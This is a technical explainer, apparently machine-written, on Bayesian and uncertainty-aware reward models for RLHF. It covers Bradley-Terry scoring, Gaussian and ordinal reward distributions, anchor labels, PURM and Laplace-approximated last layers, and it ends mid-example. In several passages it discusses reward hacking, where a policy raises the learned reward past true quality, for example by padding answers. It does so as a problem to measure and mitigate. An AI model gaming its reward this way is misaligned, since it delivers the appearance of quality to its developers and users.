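# Bayesian and uncertainty-aware reward models under the Bradley-Terry model

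## Bradley-Terry reward models and the single score they give

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a language model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because human judgement is slow and expensive, while the model can score as many responses as training needs.

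The usual reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of how reliable that score is. Bayesian and uncertainty-aware reward models add this measure by using a probability distribution somewhere in the calculation. Most of them are still based on the same statistical formula for paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to a score

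The raw data are comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the record stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some collectors also allow ties, ask how strong the preference is, or have people rank four or more responses at once (a ranking of four contains six pairs). For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Such choices are always noisy. On some older preference datasets, *RewardBench* notes, annotators disagree so often that no model can get much beyond 60 to 70% accuracy.

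The network has two parts. The backbone is a language model without its final word-predicting layer, and it turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a feature vector $z = f(x,y)$. The head is a single linear layer that turns the vector into the reward:

$$r(x,y) = z^\top w .$$

The head is much smaller than the backbone. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2B, whose vector has 2,048 entries, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose vector has 4,096. The head has one weight for each entry, while the backbones have billions of weights. Training normally adjusts both parts, but some of the Bayesian methods leave the backbone unchanged and work only on the head.

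Rewards need a link to choices, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the older form of the model, in which every item has a positive strength and wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the reward be any real number and gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

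The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the log-loss over the $N$ comparisons, with $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Training a Bradley-Terry reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as the deep-learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A pair with a margin of 1 in favour of the chosen response has a loss of 0.313. If the person had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice. This is 0.269 for a correct margin of 1 and less than 0.007 for a correct margin of 5,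 so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

### Only margins are learned

Suppose two responses to one prompt have rewards 2 and 1. The margin is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the rewards were 12 and 11, the margin would still be 1, and the loss for either choice would be the same as before. No amount of preference data can therefore distinguish the two cases. More generally, adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves the margin unchanged.

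A reward of 12 means nothing on its own, and a response that scores 12 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 11 on another. Comparing raw scores requires setting the zero point some other way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each of their reward models so that the starting language model's responses scored 0 on average. With a linear head, the margin is $w^\top(z^+ - z^-)$, in the form Luo and colleagues use, so the subtraction removes whatever the two feature vectors have in common before the weights are applied.

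Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the probabilities. Doubling rewards of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability that the first response is preferred from 0.731 to 0.881. The unit of reward therefore has a meaning, even though the zero does not, and each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model used to pick good responses only has to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. The Bradley-Terry objective has this property, but so does a simpler one that works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers, and they compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Their point about ranking is fair, but the right order doesn't tell us how probable a preference is, which is what uncertainty-aware methods are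 about.

### Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and over-optimisation

The simplest use of the score is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the one with the highest reward,

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_j).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of responses a user gets. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. Gao and colleagues calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000.

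Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The language model in training, called the policy $\pi$, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model they had started with, and in outline the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

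where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. An added constant does no harm here. It raises the objective equally for every policy.

The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want and is learned from a limited number of choices. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, means raising the learned reward past the point where true quality stops rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which true reward must fall as learned reward rises. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers often win. The longest of four samples may well be the most complete, but the top-scoring answer from 10,000 samples, or from a policy trained against the score for weeks, is more likely to be padded. The amount of preference data limits how far one can safely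 optimise the learned reward. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### How researchers test a reward model

Three benchmarks are common in this literature. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, pairs a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt in four areas (chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning, which includes code). A reward model gets a pair right by scoring the chosen response higher. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and the reward model generally has to pick the one good response out of four. *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), covers chat, code, mathematics and safety with pairs in which the rejected response contains a subtle error. Each response has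 concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions, so that style can favor the rejected response. Both editions of RewardBench remain in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both.

Accuracy on such tests predicts how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling better than it predicts results with PPO. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. They also tried 17 reward models with PPO, and there the link was weak. Any decent reward model gave about the same result, and a high-scoring one could do badly if it came from a different model family than the policy. The tests also mark each pair right or wrong by the sign of the margin, so a reward model that is very confident in its errors gets the same score as one that is barely confident in them.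 The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is an exception. Its questions have several equally good answers, and part of the score depends on keeping the gaps among the good answers smaller than the gap to the bad ones.

### What the single score hides

Suppose a reward model compares two working answers to a question about sorting a list in Python, and only one includes an explanation. In 4,000 very similar training comparisons, people chose the explained answer 2,924 times, or 73.1%. The model gives that answer a margin of 1, which is well supported because sampling error alone would leave it between about 0.93 and 1.07.

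Then the same model compares two drafts of a tenancy clause in Welsh, although its training data contain no Welsh and no legal drafting. The backbone still returns two vectors, the head multiplies them by the same weights, and the result is a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.731. A careful statistician might say only that the true margin lies between −2 and 4, which puts the probability between 0.12 and 0.98. Nothing in the output distinguishes this case from the Python one, so best-of-$n$ and PPO will treat the two margins as equally reliable.

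The 27% of people who went against the majority on the Python question reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the judgements that more data would not remove. The Bradley-Terry probability represents this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't represent the epistemic uncertainty in the Welsh clause example, which more training data could reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, likewise criticises standard RLHF for using pointwise scores that neglect the uncertainty from training on a finite dataset.

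Real scores can be just as uninformative. Liu and colleagues gave a public reward model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer wrong version scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct explanation has a 0.502 probability of being preferred to the altered copy, and the longer wrong version has a 0.545 probability of being preferred to the correct one. A reader cannot tell from these numbers whether the training data gave the model plenty of evidence that people hardly care about the difference, or almost no evidence either way.

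The standard model can also be described as a probabilistic model with the uncertainty set to zero. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the preference probability as an average over possible feature vectors and recover the standard model by putting all the probability on one vector. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution of reward. The alternatives differ in which quantity gets a distribution, and many use the same few Bayesian tools.

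### Prior, posterior, variational inference and the ELBO

A Bayesian treats an unknown quantity as having a probability distribution and revises the distribution as data come in. Let the unknown be the weights $w$. The prior is the distribution before any comparisons. A common choice puts each weight near zero, with a spread $\tau$:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2 I).$$

The posterior is the distribution after the data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choices, which here is a product of Bradley-Terry terms, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

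$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)} .$$

A toy example shows what a posterior adds to a single estimate. The only unknown is the margin between two responses, which can be −1, 0 or 1, each with a prior probability of one third. If seven out of ten people prefer the first response, the posterior probabilities are 0.01, 0.31 and 0.68. If 700 out of 1,000 prefer it, practically all the probability goes to a margin of 1. Maximum likelihood, with the margin free to take any value, gives an estimate of 0.85 in both cases.

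For a real reward model nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, since $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a manageable family $\mathcal{Q}$, for instance normal distributions with adjustable means and variances:

$$q^\star = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

This looks circular, because the unknown posterior is still in the formula. The way round it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which contains only things one can compute or estimate by sampling:

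$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The ELBO plus the divergence of $q$ from the posterior always equals $\log p(D)$, a constant. Pushing the ELBO up therefore pushes that divergence down by the same amount. The first term rewards fit to the recorded choices, and the second charges for moving away from the prior. For the toy case with seven votes out of ten the figures are:

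| Candidate $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | KL from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the prior | −7.73 | 0 | −7.73 |
| Certain that the margin is 1 | −6.13 | 1.10 | −7.23 |
| Exact posterior | −6.43 | 0.42 | −6.85 |

Complete certainty about the score fits the votes best but does worse overall, because ten votes are too few to justify it. Maximum-likelihood training optimizes only the fit, shown in the first column, so it gives a single value however few votes there are.

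## A distribution of reward for each response

The ten votes in the toy example leave two doubts about the next vote. The margin might be 0 or 1, and even someone who knew it could not say how one more person would choose. A standard identity for variances separates these doubts. Let $Y$ be 1 if the next person picks the first response and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the prompt with its two responses, and let $\theta$ be whatever the model is unsure of, in this case the margin. In the form that *RewardUQ* uses,

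$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

The epistemic term is the variance of the predicted probability over the values of $\theta$ that remain plausible. The aleatoric term is the variance of a coin toss, $p(1-p)$, averaged over the same values. For the toy margin, which starts with equal chances of being −1, 0 or 1, the figures are:

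| Votes for the first response | Predicted probability | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.036 | 0.214 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.654 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.000 | 0.197 |

A thousand votes remove the epistemic part. They leave most of the aleatoric part, because three people in ten still prefer the other response.

### Whether the reward itself is random

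Researchers disagree about where the aleatoric part belongs. *RewardUQ* treats the reward of a response as a fixed number and each choice as random, with probabilities that depend on the margin, so any uncertainty about the reward must be epistemic. A Gaussian reward model instead draws each response's reward from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the person chooses after the draw. The same paper shows that this amounts to adding normal noise to the margin, which flattens the logistic curve. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when there is no noise, and every choice approaches 50:50 as the noise grows.

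Part of the dispute is only about description, because the Bradley-Terry noise can be placed in the person's choice or in the utilities without changing any prediction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write Bradley-Terry as a model of random utilities. Each response's utility is $r$ plus noise from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and the person picks the response with the higher utility. The difference between two such noises has a logistic distribution with a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. The substantive difference is that Bradley-Terry gives the noise the same size for every response, while a Gaussian reward model allows some responses to be noisier than others. Duan and colleagues use a distribution over each response's features to represent the ambiguity of human judgement, and a separate distribution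 over the last layer's weights to represent the model's uncertainty.

Noise can vary because the data leave out something that mattered to the judges. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) called this hidden context and proposed distributional preference learning to detect it. Suppose half the judges rate answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and nobody records which. Detailed instructions for picking a lock may be worth 2 to the helpfulness judges and −2 to the harmlessness judges, while a bland remark about locks is worth 0 to everyone. Both answers have a mean of 0, but the instructions have a standard deviation of 2. Distributional preference learning fits a distribution to each response, either a mean with a variance or a set of graded categories. An unusually wide distribution can indicate hidden context, but the method does not try to work out which judge holds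 which view.

Siththaranjan and co-authors also showed that an ordinary reward model trained on such mixed data ranks responses by Borda count, which is in effect the share of comparisons a response would win against the alternatives. A response that a small majority slightly prefers can then outrank one that the minority needs badly.

### Thurstone's model and MacKay's approximation

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, proposed random values of this kind in 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry's paper. In his model each item makes an impression of normally distributed strength, and a person prefers the item that happens to make the stronger one. Let two rewards have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. If they are independent, the margin is also normal, with mean $\mu=\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $s^2=s_1^2+s_2^2$. The probability of preferring the first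 response is the probability that the margin is positive:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit form. A margin with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.62 gives a probability of 0.73. As the standard deviation approaches zero the probability approaches 1, since the variance is the only noise in the model.

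The Gaussian models described here assume that the two responses' rewards are independent, so they leave out the correlation term in Thurstone's general formula, which gives the margin a variance of $s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2$. This matters when some judges are strict and others lenient, and each judge marks both responses up or down by the same amount. The rewards then vary a lot from judge to judge, but the margin does not vary at all. To fit these judges, the models would have to give both responses a variance of zero. Even a correctly fitted variance therefore describes only the disagreement that affects choices.

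Other models keep the logistic curve and average it over the normal margin:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\int \sigma(t)\,\mathcal{N}(t;\mu,s^2)\,dt .$$

This integral has no closed form. The physicist David MacKay published a convenient approximation in 1992, for neural networks that classify. It starts from the fact that the logistic curve looks much like a stretched normal one, $\sigma(t)\approx\Phi(\lambda t)$. Setting $\lambda^2=\pi/8$ gives both curves a slope of 1/4 at zero. The average of the stretched normal curve has an exact formula:

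$$\int \Phi(\lambda t)\,\mathcal{N}(t;\mu,s^2)\,dt=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\mu}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2s^2}}\right).$$

Converting back to the logistic curve gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Uncertainty in the reward margin shrinks its effective size, which moves the preference probability toward 0.5. With a mean margin of 1, the probability is 0.731 when the margin has no variance, 0.651 when its variance is 4, and 0.575 when its variance is 25.

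### Why votes on one pair cannot fix the variance

Under the same formula, different combinations of mean and variance can give the same probability. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 7.64, the square root is 2 and the probability is $\sigma(1)=0.731$. A mean of 1 with no variance also gives 0.731, as does a mean of 3 with a variance of 20.4. (The exact integral for the mean of 2 is 0.729, and a slightly smaller variance would close that gap.) If 73% of people prefer the first response, we can't distinguish these cases by collecting more votes on this pair. The difference matters to anyone who wants to discount uncertain rewards, because the case with no variance needs no discount and a case with high variance needs a large one.

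Fang and colleagues prove a general version for Thurstone's form. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, as in Bradley-Terry, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Because people compare responses only within a prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. A standard deviation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore need not mean that people disagree more about the first. The averaged logistic form rules out exact rescaling because the logistic curve sets a unit, but the trade-off within each pair remains.

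Comparisons among three or more responses can show that some rewards have variance. Suppose responses A, B and C have mean rewards 2, 1 and 0, and only B's reward has a variance, of 7.64. By MacKay's approximation, A beats B in 62% of comparisons, B beats C in 62%, and A beats C in 88%. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the two 62% figures would predict 73% for A against C. The three frequencies therefore rule out a model without variance, but they don't determine how large the variances are. In Thurstone's form, $n$ responses have $2n-2$ unknowns after fixing shift and scale, and $n(n-1)/2$ pairings. With five responses, the frequencies outnumber the unknowns for the first time, ten to eight. Each pairing needs many votes, and preference datasets often have just one pair of responses for a prompt.

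A neural network pools evidence across prompts because it assigns similar means and variances to similar texts. The fitted variance therefore depends on which texts the network treats as similar, an assumption that cannot be tested with votes on single pairs.

### Anchor labels

The remedy of Fang and colleagues is to collect labels for single responses as well as pairs. Each label records whether a response's utility clears a fixed threshold, and there are two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Together they sort responses into something like bad, normal and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of clearing the two thresholds and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

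$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ now belong to a single response. Put the thresholds at −1 and 1, and suppose a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. A response that clears the low threshold 97.7% of the time and the high one 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 1. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they also make variances comparable across prompts. They work best at a moderate distance from each other. Two close thresholds give nearly the same information twice, and responses clear a very extreme one almost always or almost never.

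The model has one linear head for the mean and another for the variance. Training combines a loss that fits the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of reducing the votes to a single winner, with a loss that fits the anchor labels. A theorem gives the rate at which both estimates approach the true functions, but this rate is very slow at the scale of a language model. The error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the two datasets, $d$ is the length of the feature vector and $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the true functions. With 2,048 features and $\alpha=2$, a million times more data would reduce the error by about 1.3 percent.

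The practical anchors are also weaker than those in the proof. The theory requires every label to come from a draw of the random utility. Fang and colleagues instead take a score from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, and cut the scores at two quantiles. Each response then has one fixed score, so there are no repeated draws to show how much its utility varies. The anchor loss allows variance only where the network cannot predict which side of a threshold the score falls on. The learned variance may therefore partly measure how hard the outside scorer is to imitate.

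Their clearest test of the variances is a simulation, where they know the true values. They generated 10,000 training examples from artificial features, with true standard deviations between 0.01 and 3, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The two-anchor model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while models trained on preferences alone did not. It still outperformed the plain Gaussian model when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

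The experiments on real data used datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The accuracies are for models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data and test | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
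| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

A variance head without anchors performs about as well as Bradley-Terry, as we would expect if the votes don't determine the variance. Anchors help substantially on RewardBench but barely on PPE-P. The variance may contribute little to the RewardBench gain, because the anchors also provide information about quality from a stronger model, which none of the baselines receives. Fang and colleagues also found that the plain Gaussian model's standard deviations closely followed its means, and that anchors weakened this link. The variance learned with anchors therefore doesn't merely repeat the mean, but this doesn't show that it matches human disagreement.

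### PURM and the overlap of distributions

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, or PURM, learns variances from ordinary pairwise choices, without any anchors. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, put two heads on a language model. One outputs the mean reward and the other the logarithm of its standard deviation, which keeps the standard deviation positive. The likelihood is the averaged logistic curve, and they estimate it by sampling. For each training pair they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the margin, draw standard normal numbers $\varepsilon_k$, and take

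$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(\mu+s\,\varepsilon_k).$$

Writing the random margin as $\mu+s\,\varepsilon_k$ is called the reparameterisation trick. It keeps $\mu$ and $s$ explicit in the formula, so the gradient of the log-loss reaches both heads.

Sun and colleagues explain how this training can produce a variance. The logistic curve bends downwards for positive margins and upwards for negative ones, so extra spread lowers the likelihood of a correctly ranked pair and raises that of a wrongly ranked one. Increasing the variance from 0 to 4 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.429 when the margin is 1, and lowers it from 1.313 to 1.053 when the margin is −1. Training therefore widens the distributions where the model's ranking is wrong. Shrinking the margin would also lower the loss there, and the likelihood of a single pair doesn't determine which of the two changes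 occurs.

They do not use the standard deviation directly as the measure of uncertainty, on the grounds that a given spread means less when the means are far apart. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

$$BC=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

The overlap between two reward distributions is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are well separated. Distributions with means of 0 and 1 have an overlap of 0.88 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.14 if both are 0.25. The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other prompt-response pairs.

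The formula gives this measure two weaknesses. First, it averages over different prompts, although preference data do not fix the zero point of each prompt's rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no predicted choice, yet it can greatly change the uncertainty. Second, a very high reward looks certain because it is far from the others. If most rewards lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary response with a mean of 0 has an overlap near 1. A response with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has an overlap of only about 0.24, although its standard deviation, the usual measure of uncertainty, is five times as large. An over-optimised response may have this combination of a high mean and a large standard deviation.

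Sun and colleagues trained PURM on four preference datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, and tested its mean rewards on RewardBench. Its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for the standard model and 84.8% for the average of an ensemble of five, which takes five times as much compute. On the Chat Hard questions, PURM was right 50.2% of the time and had a log-loss of 1.02. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every comparison would give a log-loss of 0.69, so PURM must often have given the worse response a much higher mean reward. A useful variance should be large on such questions.

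In a test that reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. The spread of the ensemble did not follow this pattern. But the overlap measure could pass this test with a constant variance. If every standard deviation is fixed at 1 and people originally agree on a pair, MacKay's approximation gives overlaps of 0.34, 0.85 and 1 when the model is fitted to votes with 10%, 30% and 50% of labels reversed. The overlap rises only because the means move closer together. The ensemble's result is not a failure, because its spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, and five models that all learn that opinion is evenly split will agree with one another.

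To test epistemic uncertainty, Sun and colleagues compared chat questions from RewardBench with five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics and one each of legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on all five unfamiliar datasets than on the chat questions, while the ensemble was about equally uncertain on everything. This is better evidence for PURM, since a method that could reliably detect unfamiliar data would flag the Welsh tenancy clause. But they measured PURM's uncertainty by averaging the overlap between the responses' reward distributions within each dataset, and this overlap also rises when the model gives the responses similar mean rewards. Comparing only the standard deviations would show whether the distributions were wider on the unfamiliar data. In their reinforcement-learning runs, subtracting the overlap worked better than subtracting the standard deviation.

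### A distribution over quality grades

A normal distribution cannot show that half the judges love an answer and half hate it. It can only put the mean in the middle, where nobody's opinion is, and widen the spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces it with a probability for each of a finite set of quality grades, which may have two peaks. The language model's ordinary output layer supplies these probabilities, so there is no separate reward head. The probability of the observed choice is the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn independently for the rejected response:

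$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sum_{k} p^+(k)\sum_{j<k}p^-(j).$$

The sum can be computed exactly, without sampling. Suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for grades 2, 3 and 4, and the rejected response has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the same grades. The chosen response then wins with probability 0.52, loses with probability 0.15 and ties with probability 0.33. Training penalizes ties as well as losses. The gradient moves the chosen response's probability towards the top grade and the rejected response's towards the bottom grade, so a pair on which everyone agrees ends up with two narrow distributions.

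The paper presents the width of the distribution as a sign of both the model's confidence and human disagreement, but a single width cannot distinguish the two. Preference votes also do not uniquely determine the grade distributions. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the model can give A grade 3 with certainty and split B between grade 1 (73%) and grade 5 (27%). Or it can give B grade 3 with certainty and split A between grade 5 (73%) and grade 1 (27%). The predicted probability is 0.73 in both cases, so the votes do not show which response divides opinion.

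The paper also describes region flooding tuning, a training method that uses labels of good, normal and bad, much like the anchors of Fang and colleagues. Each label corresponds to a range of grades, and training concentrates a response's probability within its range. Confining the scores to a range would make the gradient constant and stall training, so the method still pushes the chosen response toward higher grades and the rejected response toward lower ones. Only some of the data need labels. The labels tie the grades to absolute quality, but a single label of "good" also removes the second peak from the distribution for an answer that divides opinion.

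The accuracy results for this model are weak evidence about the widths of its predicted distributions. Built on Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 68.5% over three benchmarks (PPE-P, PPE-C and RMB), and 68.9% with region flooding. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek averaged 64.3%. The lead comes entirely from RMB, where the model scored 75.6% without flooding and the Bradley-Terry model scored 57.9%. On PPE-P the Bradley-Terry model was ahead, 68.3% to 63.9%. The two also have different base models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of predicting a distribution. The widths could be tested directly by having several people grade the same answers and comparing the spread of their grades with the spread the model predicts.

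## A posterior distribution over the model's weights

PURM and the Gaussian models compute both the mean and the variance for each response with one fixed set of weights, so their variance for a tenancy clause in Welsh is an extrapolation, like their mean. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the weights themselves. Many settings of the weights fit the training comparisons about equally well, and if these settings give very different margins for a new pair, the data don't determine that margin. A posterior over the weights measures how much the margin varies across these settings.

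### The Bayesian linear head

The simplest method keeps the backbone fixed and treats only the head's weights $w$ as unknown. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) describes models of this kind as Bayesian linear or logistic regression on features learned by a network. The regression is logistic for Bradley-Terry choices.

Let $d_i=z_i^+-z_i^-$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, so that the margin is $m_i=w^\top d_i$. The prior is $\mathcal{N}(0,\lambda^{-1}I)$, where $\lambda$ is the precision, or one divided by the variance. The negative logarithm of prior times likelihood is, apart from a constant,

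$$J(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(w^\top d_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The most probable weights $\hat w$ minimise $J$. They are the ordinary Bradley-Terry weights with a penalty on large values.

The exact posterior is out of reach here too. A common alternative to variational inference is the Laplace approximation, which *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) uses for tennis results. The approximation replaces $J$ with its second-order Taylor expansion around the minimum, where the gradient is zero:

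$$J(w)\approx J(\hat w)+\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w).$$

The negative logarithm of a normal density is also quadratic, so the approximate posterior is $\mathcal{N}(\hat w,H^{-1})$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The gradient of $J$ is $-\sum_i(1-\sigma(m_i))\,d_i+\lambda w$, and differentiating once more gives the formula that appears in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

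$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,d_i d_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

Each comparison adds an outer product $d_id_i^\top$, which makes $J$ steeper along $d_i$ and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. The factor in front is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.197 for a margin of 1 and less than 0.007 for a margin of 5. A reward $w^\top z$ is a linear function of normally distributed weights, so it is normal as well, with mean $\hat w^\top z$ and standard deviation

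$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Stopping at the last layer has practical advantages. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, and computing it takes a full pass over the data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a head with about 512 weights, so the Hessian had about 262,000 entries. A Hessian for all 70 million weights of the base model would take up some 20 petabytes. This full Hessian could also be indefinite, meaning that $J$ curves downwards in some directions, and then its inverse would not be a valid covariance. A linear head on a fixed backbone avoids this problem because no comparison can add negative curvature and the prior adds $\lambda$ in every direction.

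### An example with two features

Suppose the feature vector has only two entries. Feature 1 measures how much explanation an answer contains, and feature 2 is large for text in Welsh. There are 100 training comparisons, in which the responses differ by one unit of feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. The prior precision is 1. Many implementations leave out the factor $\sigma(m_i)(1-\sigma(m_i))$, and the Hessian is then

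$$H=\begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of feature 1 has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. One unit of feature 2 has an uncertainty of 1.0, the same as before training. With the factor of 0.25 for an evenly split pair, the first entry of the matrix is 26 and the uncertainty along feature 1 is about 0.20. The factor depends on how the people voted:

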